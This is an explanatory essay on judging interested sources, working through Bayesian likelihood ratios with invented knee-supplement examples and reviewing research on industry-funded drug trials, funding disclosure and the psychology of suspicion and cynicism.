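*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute themselves, but denies that judging the experts' reliability instead will dependably give them better justified beliefs. The objection has some force when a novice knows only that both experts have something to gain. Probability theory can't supply the missing knowledge, but it shows which facts about an interest matter.

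### What an interest does to the evidence

A statement is evidence for a claim to the extent that the source is more likely to make it if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this: it is the first probability divided by the second. Bayes' theorem then gives the effect on belief:

odds after hearing the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 that the supplement works, or odds of 1 to 1. A disinterested source would say "it works" with probability 0.8 if the supplement works and 0.2 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 1 and the probability rises to 0.80. A source with something to sell would say the same with probability 0.95 if the supplement works and 0.60 if it doesn't. The ratio is then only about 1.6, so the probability rises to about 0.61. A pure advocate would say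 "it works" either way, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.5.

| Source and statement | Probability if it works | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested: "it works" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Interested: "it works" | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.61 |
| Pure advocate: "it works" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Disinterested: "it does not work" | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
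| Interested: "it does not work" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.11 |

A reader who believed the maker's statement and then learns who made it should therefore move back toward 0.5, the prior they held before the statement, but normally not below it. "The seller says it works, so it probably doesn't" is the real fallacy, because even the pure advocate's statement is no evidence either way about whether the supplement works.

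An interest raises both probabilities in the table, but only the rise in false announcements, from 0.20 to 0.60, makes the seller's statement weaker evidence. If the seller were more likely than a disinterested source to announce a real success (0.95) but no more likely to announce a false one (0.20), its statement would be slightly better evidence, giving a probability of about 0.83. It is therefore useful to ask what an interested source would have said if the supplement didn't work. A maker that faces heavy fines for false health claims might say "it works" about an ineffective supplement only 30% of the time, and its statement would then raise the probability to 0.76. The maker's earnings matter only if they change that 30%.

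These probabilities are invented, and an assistant will rarely have good estimates of the real ones. Still, the calculation prevents some common mistakes, such as blaming the source for a claim's low starting plausibility. If the supplement had only a 10% chance of working before anyone endorsed it, the interested source's endorsement would raise that to about 15%, and a disinterested source's endorsement would raise it only to about 31%. A reader who doubts the claim may attribute that doubt to the seller's motive, when most of it comes from the claim's low starting plausibility.

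Another mistake is to treat a slight suspicion as a strong one. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that an apparently disinterested source is secretly a pure advocate. Averaged over the two possibilities, the probability that the source says "it works" is 0.82 if it does and 0.28 if it doesn't. The statement therefore raises the probability that it works to about 0.75, compared with 0.80 if there were no suspicion. Even a 50% chance of advocacy leaves it at 0.60. Discarding the statement would make sense only if the assistant were sure the source was a pure advocate.

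Agreement among interested sources can also support a claim. If three of them independently say "it works", together they raise the probability to about 0.80, as much as one disinterested source does. But sellers of the same supplement are seldom independent. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Since they would agree with him whether or not he was right, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word. In general, a second source adds support only if it is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Ten websites that copy the maker's press release therefore provide no more support than the press release alone, even if their owners are disinterested and sincere.

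### When belief should fall below the prior

The rule about moving back to the prior and stopping there has an exception. Belief should fall below the prior when the source is more likely to make the statement if the claim is false than if it is true, which means the likelihood ratio is below 1.

A source's interest can be evidence against its claim when the source wants to harm the listener, but also in ordinary commerce. Suppose a pharmacy pays its staff a bonus for selling products that don't sell on their own. An assistant might recommend a supplement with probability 0.6 if it is useless and 0.3 if it is good. The recommendation should then lower a customer's belief that the supplement is good from 0.5 to about 0.33. A bonus alone wouldn't justify this drop, which depends on the pharmacy paying it mainly for bad products.

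Treating omissions as evidence, as Mowshowitz advises, can also lower a reader's belief in a claim below the prior. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, by Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, gives the example of an investigator with pharmaceutical funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. Suppose the maker of the capsules advertises that "some patients improved". If the capsules worked, the maker could probably have advertised that most patients improved, so it would use the weaker wording only 10% of the time. If they didn't work, it would use the weaker wording 90% of the time. The advert should then lower belief that the capsules work from 0.5 to 0.10, although every word in it is true and favourable. This inference assumes that the maker could have made a stronger claim if the capsules worked. A small company that has never run a trial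 can't advertise the results of one, so its vague advert is weaker evidence that the capsules fail.

### Statements against interest

The last row of the table shows why it helps to consider a source's interests. If the seller says "it does not work", belief that the product works falls from 0.5 to about 0.11. The same words from a disinterested source would lower it only to 0.20. The seller's admission is stronger evidence because sellers seldom say this when their product works.

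On these figures, the seller says "it works" 77.5% of the time and "it does not work" 22.5% of the time, which is why the first is weak evidence and the second is strong. A listener who knows this expects, on average, to end up at 0.5, because frequent small increases in confidence balance rare large decreases. So a critic who dismisses a company's good news because of its interest can't consistently dismiss its bad news too.

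The point helps with a difficulty that Krabbe and Walton call the Houtlosser dilemma. If Wilma says that acid rain isn't serious, critics can mention her seat on the coal board. If she says that it is serious, they can call her a hypocrite for working in the industry that causes it. She seems open to attack either way, but her two statements differ greatly as evidence about acid rain. Her seat on the board is a reason to discount her reassurance and to take her warning more seriously than a stranger's. The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but it doesn't make acid rain any less serious.

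People seem to reason somewhat like this already, as the students in Wood's experiment did with the lawyer from the industrial side. Real admissions of this kind are rare in at least one area of medicine. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 5% of company-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of nonprofit-sponsored ones.

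In the table, the seller must say one thing or the other, but a real company can keep quiet. If it has tested its product and would normally publish good news, its silence may be much like saying "it does not work". An assistant can draw this inference only when it has reason to think the company ran a test.

It is also easy to misjudge which claims serve a source's interest. A maker that says its old capsules do nothing may be about to launch a more expensive version. A seller can also profit from small confessions, because listeners reward candour. Saying "they taste dreadful" does the seller little harm and makes "but they work" sound more honest. The confession is good evidence about the taste, and perhaps some evidence that the seller is honest in general, but the claim that the capsules work is still not a statement against interest.

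### What an error reveals about motive

An assistant can use the same arithmetic to infer the likely motive behind a false statement. Suppose 100 websites have reviewed a supplement that later research shows doesn't work. Ten of the sites are pure advocates, and the other 90 are disinterested and have the same error rate as before, 0.2. All ten advocates said the supplement works, and so did 18 of the disinterested sites. If the assistant picks one of the 28 sites that were wrong at random, the probability that it is an advocate is 10 in 28, or about 36%.

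So the error raises the probability of advocacy from 10% to 36%, but an honest mistake is still more likely. If the same site makes a second error in a product's favour, about a different supplement, the probability of advocacy rises to about 74%, and after a third it is 93%. These figures assume that a disinterested site makes each mistake independently, so if a reviewer misreads one study and repeats the misreading on three pages, that counts as one error.

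The result also depends heavily on how often honest sources make errors. If disinterested reviewers made this kind of mistake only 5% of the time, one error would raise the probability of advocacy to 69%. The same error is therefore stronger evidence of advocacy in a careful publication than in a careless blog. But the assistant should probably be less suspicious of the careful publication to begin with, since it is less likely to be a front for a seller.

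Honest reviewers can also be biased. Suppose 20 of the 90 honest reviewers are enthusiasts who believe in supplements and endorse a useless one 60% of the time. Twelve enthusiasts will wrongly endorse it, along with 14 of the other 70 honest reviewers and all ten advocates. The probability that a mistaken site belongs to a pure advocate is now only about 28%, slightly lower than the probability that it belongs to an enthusiast. A critic who assumes that every reviewer is either neutral or deliberately promoting the product will overestimate the likelihood of deliberate promotion.

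All of this assumes that the supplement doesn't work. If the assistant is undecided, at 0.5, a site's claim that it works raises the probability that the site is an advocate only from 10% to about 18%. These figures support Lewis's order, in which a critic shows that a claim is wrong before explaining why someone makes it. Most of the evidence about motive comes from having established the error, so a critic who skips that step has much less evidence than they think.

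### A model of the vigilant listener

The probabilities used so far for an interested source were assumptions. In *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) derive them from the adviser's motives. They separate incentives (what the adviser gains) from intentions (how much the adviser cares about the listener). *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* sets out the model and tests it on people.

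It begins with what the speaker wants. If the listener takes some action, such as buying the capsules, the listener gets a reward R_L and the speaker gets a reward R_S. The speaker cares about a mixture of the two:

joint reward = λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone entirely selfish to 1 for someone who cares only about the listener. Suppose the speaker can recommend either capsules, which earn the speaker a commission, or an exercise course, which is better for the listener's knees. If each benefit counts as 1, the joint reward is 1 − λ for the capsules and λ for exercise. The speaker prefers to recommend exercise if λ is 0.8 and the capsules if λ is 0.2.

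In the model, the speaker then imagines a naive listener, works out how likely that listener is to take each action after each possible recommendation, and calculates each recommendation's expected joint reward. The probability that the speaker makes a recommendation is proportional to exp(β × expected joint reward), so a speaker with a larger β more reliably picks the better option. Speakers with a small β often recommend something that doesn't serve even their own aims.

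Finally, a vigilant listener who hears "buy the capsules" reasons backwards from the recommendation. Given the speaker's commission and benevolence, the listener compares how likely the speaker would be to say this if the capsules were the better choice and if they weren't. This is the likelihood calculation again, but the listener now estimates the two probabilities from the speaker's motives.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the model. Suppose the naive listener always follows advice, β is 4, and the odds that the capsules are better than exercise start out even. A recommendation from a friend with a λ of 0.8 raises the listener's belief that the capsules are better to 0.96 without a commission and 0.92 with one. A recommendation from a stranger with a λ of 0.2 raises it to 0.69 without a commission and 0.52 with one. The commission weakens the stranger's advice far more because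 the friend mostly ignores it. If λ is 0, the commissioned speaker recommends the capsules equally often whether or not they are better, so belief stays at 0.50. Belief never drops below 0.50, however selfish the speaker is, as long as the speaker's gain is unrelated to the listener's.

### How closely people follow the model

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 626 adults in the United States. In one scenario, participants imagined that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommended a credit card and would receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. For each of the 16 combinations, they rated how strongly they agreed that the card was a much better choice for them than other cards. Other participants answered similar questions about a house or a medical prescription. All participants also rated how much the advisers cared about them and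 how attractive the bonuses were, and the researchers used these ratings as inputs to the model.

Participants believed the recommendation less as the bonus grew and more when the adviser was close to them. A bonus made less difference when it went to someone they trusted. Across the 16 combinations, average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at .96 for the credit card, .94 for the house and .99 for the prescription, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match.

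Those figures are high partly because they compare averages, which smooth out individual differences, and because the researchers had adjusted three of the model's parameters to fit the data. For individual participants, the mean correlation was .60. A crude rule with nothing to adjust, which subtracts the adviser's incentive from the adviser's benevolence, accounted for about the same share of the variation as the full model (31.9% compared with 31.7%). The full model better predicted how much each increase in the bonus would matter with different advisers. Still, from the first experiment alone, one could reasonably conclude that people use the crude rule.

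The second experiment, with 555 adults, separated the two explanations by linking the adviser's payoff to the participant's. The adviser and the new cardholder split the referral bonus equally. Houses carried high commissions when their owners needed to sell urgently and offered steep discounts, and drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. The crude rule still predicts that a bigger payment to the adviser lowers belief, but the model predicts that it raises belief, because a large reward for the adviser now signals a large reward for the participant.

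A parameter ρ, from −1 to 1, represents this link. When ρ is 0, the speaker's payment carries no information about the product. When ρ is 0.5, a listener who learns that the speaker gets the maximum payment puts the probability that the product is good at 0.75, before hearing any recommendation. When ρ is −0.5, the probability is 0.25, as with the pharmacy that pays its staff to clear bad stock.

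Participants' belief rose with the size of the payment, as the model predicted, and their average ratings correlated with its predictions at .96 in all three scenarios. The crude rule's predictions correlated negatively with the ratings (−.59, −.21 and −.49). A rule that added the incentive would have worked here but failed in the first experiment, so people weren't applying one fixed rule about paid advice. The researchers acknowledge that people may still switch between simple rules depending on the situation.

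It is less clear that the shared payments made participants trust the advisers more. Half of a $1,000 bonus makes a credit card a better choice whoever recommends it, and a steep discount does the same for a house. In the medical scenario, the payment is instead a sign that the doctor is good at the job. The researchers also explained how the payoffs were linked, corrected participants who got it wrong, and excluded 83 who still hadn't understood. The experiment therefore shows that people can use such a link once they know about it, but it doesn't show that they would spot it in an advert. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, report limits even in a simple game where people guess a rectangle's size and position from clues, some of which are random or deliberately misleading. The model's value as a standard of good reasoning doesn't depend on how well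 people do, and Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, have used it to assess AI systems.

An assistant can look for such links itself. If the capsule maker refunds every customer whose knees still hurt after three months, it earns most when its customers get better, and its profits are a weaker reason to doubt its claims. The assistant would have to check how many dissatisfied customers get their money back.

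## How funding affects research, and how disclosure affects readers

The probabilities in the supplement calculations were invented, because nobody has measured how often supplement sellers endorse useless products. Researchers have come much closer to such a measurement for drugs. Most clinical trial reports name their funders, so it is fairly easy to compare company-funded trials with others in the same area of medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* says that researchers have been making such comparisons for 25 years, often treating them like medical studies in which industry funding is the treatment. The analogy is imperfect because nobody assigns the funding at random.

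### What sponsorship does to drug trials

The best-known summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers, covering more than 8,000 trials, that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. They reported risk ratios, calculated as the share of manufacturer-sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it.

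| Feature of the study | Risk ratio, industry vs other | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

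If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 industry studies did. About 16 of those 76 favourable results, or a fifth, would be surplus. That is a real distortion, but a reader who rejected all 76 would also lose 60 results of the kind that independent researchers report. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support a conclusion either way.

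Reviewers usually judge a trial by using a checklist to see whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, hid upcoming assignments from the staff who enrolled patients, followed patients to the end and reported the outcomes they had planned. Cochrane's reviewers found no difference between industry and other studies on any of these points. Industry studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting the product. So an assistant could find nothing wrong with the knee supplement trial on the checklist, and the report could still favor the maker.

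Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, told Medical Xpress that it provided "definitive evidence" of bias (*Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products*, 2017). That is stronger than the review's own grades for the quality of the evidence, which were moderate for favourable results and low for favourable conclusions. Some of the excess of favourable findings may also have an innocent explanation, because companies may mostly pay for trials of products that already look promising, and more of those products may really work. But this wouldn't explain why the conclusions of industry studies match their own results less often, since a good drug should improve both. Only six papers measured this mismatch, but it is the hardest finding to explain innocently.

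The review's searches ended in 2015. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) gives newer figures for 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for trials in general, because doctors have more reason to cite a trial of a drug that works. Trials that made their full protocol available were no less likely to favour the sponsor.

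The size of the effect may differ a lot between fields. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsorship. Most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias, so the usual checks again did not distinguish the two groups. With only four sponsored reviews, the ratio between these proportions is very imprecise (the confidence interval runs from about 2 to 127), but the result is a reason not to apply the figure for drugs to a food supplement.

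### Selection without lying

A company can get these results without anyone lying. Medical Xpress reports that, according to the Cochrane authors, a sponsor can influence how a study's question is framed, how the study is designed and conducted, how the data are analysed, which results are reported and how the conclusions are spun.

Suppose the capsule maker prints only true statements. It can still test the capsules against a placebo and never against an exercise course. If it has to test them against a painkiller, it can choose a low dose of the painkiller. If it suspects the benefit fades by the twelfth week, it can measure pain after four. It can also begin its summary with the group of patients who improved most and leave the average for a later page.

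A company can also run several trials and publish only the best one. If a useless product has a 5% chance of looking good in any single trial, a company that runs twenty trials has a 64% chance of getting at least one good result. The researchers may not be free to publish the other trials. Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR*, write that sponsors commonly make agreements that limit the independence of academic authors.

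A sponsor can also influence a field by choosing which researchers to support, without interfering in their work. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, point out that a company may support scientists whose topics and methods already tend to produce findings it likes. In their sample of 295 papers, ties to social media companies were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation and rare in work on the dynamics of the platforms. Even if each study is sound, someone who reads all of them could easily conclude that users cause most of the problem, because fewer people with access to the companies' data have studied the platforms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether the companies changed scientists' interests or supported scientists whose interests already suited them.

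Selection weakens evidence more when the source had more to choose from. Suppose a customer is satisfied with probability 0.7 if the capsules work and 0.3 if they don't, and a reader initially thinks there is a 0.5 probability that they work. Testimonials from three satisfied customers picked at random would raise that probability to 0.93. If the maker picked the same three testimonials from ten customers, the probability should rise only to 0.62, and if it picked them from fifty, the probability should barely rise.

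Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested whether people take this into account. A sender saw some pieces of evidence about a hidden number and could show a receiver one of them, or in other versions up to three. The sender wanted the receiver to guess high but couldn't forge evidence, while the receiver wanted to guess correctly. The researchers varied how many pieces the sender saw, from only as many as could be shown to 10 or 50.

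Senders with no evidence to spare often hid bad evidence, while those with plenty hid almost nothing and showed the best pieces instead. Receivers became more sceptical as the supply grew, but they still guessed too high. Selected evidence and hidden evidence led to mistakes of about the same size, but selection was much more common, so it did more damage overall. Some senders also held back flattering evidence when the truth was unflattering, which made messages more informative than the theory predicted. Readers of an advert may well do worse than these receivers because, unlike them, they usually don't know how much evidence the sender has.

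Fang and colleagues modelled two kinds of listener. One assumes that speakers want to inform. It learns quickly from speakers who do, but is easily led by those who don't. The other considers what else the speaker could have said. It gets closer to the truth even when the speaker only wants to persuade, but it needs more evidence. The same group, with a new co-author, studied actual failures of vigilance in *Selective truths* (2026). According to Robinson and colleagues' summary of that paper, speakers can exploit the inferences they expect listeners to draw, and listeners aren't vigilant about this.

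Selecting facts can do as much damage as lying. In *Falsehoods offer no persuasive advantage over selective facts*, researchers used language models to write articles that put a subject in a good or bad light through selected facts, exaggerations or fabrications. The lies changed readers' opinions a lot, but no more than facts selected from mainstream news reports did.

An assistant's own answers can have the same problem. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that an AI system's medical answers can be highly misleading even when every statement accurately reflects its source documents. If the assistant reports that "the trial found less pain than with a placebo", it has described the maker's trial correctly, but it has also repeated the maker's choice of a placebo as the comparison.

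### Did doctors discount industry trials too much?

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim et al., 2012) tested how much readers mark down industry-funded research when they can also see its quality. The researchers sent summaries of trials of three made-up drugs to American specialists in internal medicine, 269 of whom responded. They varied the rigour of each trial (high, medium or low) separately from its funding. Each summary named the funder as a drug company or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, or did not mention funding.

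Compared with a medium-rigour trial, a high-rigour trial roughly tripled the doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug, and a low-rigour trial cut them by about a third. Funding also mattered at every level of rigour. Naming a company as the funder cut the odds by about a third compared with giving no funding information, and by about half compared with naming the NIH. The doctors rated the company-funded trials as less rigorous, although the descriptions of the methods were equally good.

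That last judgement looks like a mistake. The doctors had the methods in front of them, and Cochrane's findings give no reason to think industry trials are worse on the usual measures. Lower confidence in the results is easier to defend. A summary leaves out the unpublished trials and the comparison the company decided against, so two trials that look equally rigorous may not be equally trustworthy. But a doctor who lowers both the score for rigour and their confidence in the results because of the funding has counted the same fact twice.

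Whether the discount was the right size depends on which drugs the extra favourable results in industry trials are for. Suppose that half of all drugs work, and that independent trials favour 75% of the drugs that work and 25% of those that don't. A favourable independent trial then raises the probability that a drug works from 0.5 to 0.75. Industry trials are favourable 1.27 times as often as independent ones. If all the extra favourable results are for drugs that don't work, a favourable industry trial raises the probability only to 0.59. If they are split between the two groups in the same ratio as favourable independent results, it raises the probability to 0.75, as an independent trial does.

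In the worst case, then, the odds that the drug works are about half what they would be after an independent trial, which is close to the discount doctors applied relative to the NIH. The comparison is loose, because willingness to prescribe isn't the same as belief, and some of the gap was extra credit for NIH funding. Still, it suggests the doctors treated nearly all of the surplus as false. Some discount was justified, but theirs was probably at the high end.

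The doctors responded more favorably to summaries that didn't mention funding than to those that named a company. A real trial with no funding statement could easily have undisclosed company funding, so readers who respond like these doctors give companies a reason not to disclose it.

### What disclosure does to advisers

Disclosure can also change the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had students estimate the value of jars of coins they had seen only briefly and from a distance. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. In one version, the estimators learned that their adviser wanted a high estimate.

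Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden interest in a high estimate suggested about $20, and those whose interest was disclosed suggested about $24. The estimators trusted the disclosed advisers less, but not by enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their estimates averaged about $17 when the interest was hidden and $18 when it was disclosed, and disclosure left them with less money.

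Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser who expects to be discounted may exaggerate to make up for it, and may also feel freer to exaggerate because the listener has been warned. Both seem plausible for a salesman who mentions his commission. They apply less well to a trial report, where a funding statement is a routine requirement and the authors can't simply inflate the pain scores, though they can write a more enthusiastic conclusion. The advisers in the experiment were also strangers with no reputation to lose. The experiment is good evidence that disclosure can backfire, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

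Forcing a source to disclose more evidence has limits too. Farina and colleagues considered a rule requiring senders to fill every slot in their message. The rule would achieve little when senders have plenty of evidence to choose from, because they already fill the slots with the best of it.

### Interests that nobody declares

Readers who discount research only for declared interests rely on most researchers declaring them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked whether researchers do so in social media research published in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and some related journals. They searched public records for authors who, within the three to five years that each journal's rules cover, had received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for them or collaborated with their employees.

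They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers showed any sign of one, even counting acknowledgements and authors' affiliations. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. The declaration is therefore weak evidence that a paper has no ties, since it lowers the chance of them only from about 49% to 42%.

Suppose an assistant lowers its confidence by ten points in any paper with a declared tie and doesn't adjust the rest. If about 40% of papers that declare no interests have undeclared ties, and those ties distort research as much as declared ones, the assistant should lower its confidence in papers that declare no interests by about four points on average. The gap between the two groups should then be six points, but the assistant has made it ten, so it penalizes disclosure too heavily. It also wrongly treats the papers with undeclared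 ties as independent.

Hiding a tie can be a bad sign, so some undeclared ties deserve a bigger discount. But many authors may not think that a joint paper with a Google employee three years ago counts, particularly if their new paper is about Twitter. The study's definition is broad, and collaboration was the most common kind of tie. Disclosure customs also differ between fields. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that 28% of papers about language technology had an industry-affiliated author, yet the field's main association doesn't require a conflict-of-interest statement.

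Bak-Coleman and colleagues' own declaration is unusually full. Google or Meta paid for two of them to stay in hotels while attending conferences, one was listed on a $50,000 Meta grant but says he received no money from it, and Microsoft has funded their research centre. An assistant that marked papers down for mentioning companies would penalise this one but trust a paper whose authors had much closer ties and wrote "none".

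About a third of the academic editors also had industry ties, as did 30% of the reviewers whose names were public. Assuming that anonymous reviewers are similar, the researchers estimate that about 80% of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with such ties. In this field, a reader would do better to start by assuming some industry involvement than to wait for a declaration. Declarations are a much better guide in drug trials, where most reports name their funders.

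An assistant could look up the authors' past funding itself, but it would miss a lot. When the researchers compared editors' CVs with public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

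## How suspicion differs from cynicism

Since many interests go undeclared, a reader often knows only that a source might have a hidden motive. Suspicion means keeping that possibility open without concluding that the motive exists. Cynicism means assuming by default that sources are self-interested or dishonest. Suppose the assistant finds an enthusiastic review of the knee capsules on a blog that also offers readers a discount code. A suspicious reader thinks that the blogger may earn a commission on the code, or may just want to save readers some money, and looks for evidence of which it is. A cynical reader assumes the blogger is self-interested or dishonest before reading the review.

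The psychologist Steven Fein describes suspicion as a state in which people actively consider several plausible explanations for someone's behaviour, including ones the person might want to hide. Suspicion in this sense is a form of suspended judgment. It also differs from scepticism, which Behavioral Scientist's *Instead of Being Cynical, Try Becoming Skeptical* defines as a reluctance to believe claims without evidence. A sceptic may doubt the review because one person's experience with their knees is weak evidence, without ever thinking about commissions.

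### How suspicion changes people's reasoning

Fein and his colleagues studied suspicion through the correspondence bias, the common error of reading behaviour as a sign of someone's character or beliefs even when the situation explains it. Edward Jones and Victor Harris demonstrated it in 1967 with essays for or against Fidel Castro. Participants read one essay and estimated the writer's real opinion on a scale from 10 (against Castro) to 70 (for him). When they believed the writer had chosen a side, their estimates averaged about 60 for the pro-Castro essay and 17 for the anti-Castro one. The averages were still about 44 and 23 when they knew the writer had no choice.

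The gap shrank from 42 points to 21, but it should have disappeared if the instructions fully explained the essays. According to Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), Jones and Harris concluded that their participants had departed from a rational analysis, and many later experiments found the same result. Part of the remaining gap may be reasonable, because people probably write more convincingly for a side they agree with. But a reader with this bias would tend to presume that a copywriter sincerely likes the capsules, even knowing that the maker dictated the copy.

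In 1990 Fein, James Hilton and Dale Miller told some participants that a person had acted on instructions, and these participants showed the usual bias. They gave others reason to suspect that the person wanted to ingratiate himself or, in a second experiment, to get out of an unwanted job. These participants mostly resisted the bias. This is surprising, because an instruction explains the behaviour completely, while an ulterior motive is only a possible explanation. Suspecting a hidden motive seems to have made people think about causes in a way that knowing about an instruction did not.

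The third experiment ruled out the possibility that the suspicious participants were simply unwilling to judge anyone's character. In 1993 the same researchers reported that suspicious people would draw strong conclusions about a person once they learned something that made the rival explanations less plausible. A reader who suspects the blogger in this way would accept the review as sincere after finding, for example, that the code earns the blogger nothing. A reader who couldn't be reassured by any such evidence is cynical, not just suspicious.

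Experiments Fein published in 1996 again linked suspicion to more careful thinking about causes. In 1997 he and other colleagues applied the idea to mock jurors, who often struggle to disregard damaging newspaper coverage of a defendant or testimony a judge has ruled inadmissible. The jurors were better at disregarding this material when they had reason to suspect the motives of whoever had brought it to their attention.

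The essay task can't show whether suspicion makes people more accurate, because it has no real writer whose opinions the researchers could check. Trawalter, LaCosse and colleagues studied a real hidden motive. Some white people are friendly to members of minority groups partly because they don't want to seem prejudiced. Members of minority groups who were more suspicious of white people's motives were better at detecting this kind of friendliness. However, they may have had plenty of practice, unlike a reader who is new to supplement marketing.

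### Suspicion without proof can still harm a reputation

Suspicion can affect what people think of someone even if they reason carefully about that person's motive. In three experiments that Fein and Hilton published in 1994, some participants became suspicious because of the circumstances around a person's behaviour, not the behaviour itself. Suspicion could lower their opinion of the person even when they weren't convinced that an ulterior motive had played any part, particularly when they thought the person's actions or motives could affect them.

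Thinking slightly less of someone who might have an ulterior motive is defensible. If there is a 30% chance that a compliment is flattery, the person who gave it is, on average, slightly less admirable than someone whose compliments are certainly sincere. But people don't always choose the circumstances that give them a motive. If two bloggers write the same honest review and only one has a sponsor, a reader who knows this may well think worse of the sponsored blogger. The reader would then be penalising that blogger for having an interest, as if it had already influenced the review.

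Fein and Hilton's result suggests that an assistant may lower users' opinion of a source just by mentioning a possible motive. The sentence "the blogger may earn a commission" is careful and possibly true, but users considering buying the capsules have money at stake, and they may think less of the blogger even if they agree that nobody has shown there is a commission. Media literacy lessons that teach students to ask who profits from a message could have the same side effect. An assistant can reduce the harm by raising a motive only when it would change the answer, and by saying what would settle the question.

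Feeling watched can also make people more suspicious. Kramer (1994), in *The Sinister Attribution Error*, draws on research in which people who felt self-conscious or under scrutiny overestimated how much attention others were paying them. They then took others' behaviour and motives too personally and became more distrustful. For example, an employee whose manager walks past without a greeting may conclude that the manager is angry, when the manager was only distracted.

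### From suspicion to cynicism

*Towards a Social Psychology of Cynicism* (Neumann and Zaki, 2022) defines cynicism as the attitude that self-interest is people's primary motive. Cynicism is broader than suspicion, which concerns a particular person or message, but it doesn't include the belief in secret plots that psychologists call conspiracy mentality. Questionnaires measure cynicism by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I think most people would lie to get ahead".

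Cynicism can grow partly because people overestimate how much self-interest influences others. Dale Miller, one of the researchers behind the 1990 experiments, has argued that Western societies have a norm of self-interest, under which people expect one another to act for personal gain and feel they need an excuse when they don't. In an experiment he and Rebecca Ratner published in 1998, students guessed how many of their fellow students would give blood with and without payment. They expected payment to make a large difference, but it made only a small one to students' stated willingness to give blood themselves.

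Chip Heath described a similar mistake in 1999 and called it the extrinsic incentives bias. People think pay and other external rewards matter more to others than to themselves. Heath cites a survey of prospective lawyers in which 64% said they were drawn to the law by its intellectual appeal or a long-standing interest in it. Only 12% thought this was true of their peers, and 62% thought their peers were drawn by the money.

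The lawyers may have been flattering themselves, in which case they were partly right about their peers. But Neumann and Zaki note that people also sometimes exaggerate their self-interest to avoid seeming naive. If a food bank volunteer says she only goes to meet people, her friends take this as more evidence that nobody helps for the sake of helping.

Seeing someone behave generously may not make people less cynical. *No good deed goes unquestioned* (Critcher and Dunning, 2011) explains that people reinterpret good deeds as selfish, and that these "cynical reconstruals" preserve their belief in the power of self-interest. A selfish explanation is nearly always available, because kindness tends to earn gratitude, a good reputation or at least a pleasant feeling, but its availability doesn't show that it is likely.

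Suppose the capsule maker runs a trial that fails and publishes it anyway. If 80% of honest companies would publish and only 10% of dishonest ones would, a reader who put the probability that the maker is honest at 0.5 should raise it to about 0.89. A cynical reader may decide that a dishonest company would be just as likely to publish the failure, to look honest, and so stay at 0.5. That reader might be right about a particular company, but needs evidence, such as a profitable new product that the failed trial helps to sell.

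A very suspicious reader, unlike a cynic, can still learn a lot from a blogger's unfavourable review. If a reader thinks that nine out of ten bloggers like this one are pure advocates, a favourable review should raise the reader's belief that the capsules work only from 0.50 to about 0.52, on the figures used earlier for a disinterested source. But if the blogger says that the capsules don't work, belief should drop to 0.20, as it would with a source that was certainly disinterested, because a pure advocate would never say so. A cynic who assumes that a rival company must have paid for the bad review learns nothing from it.

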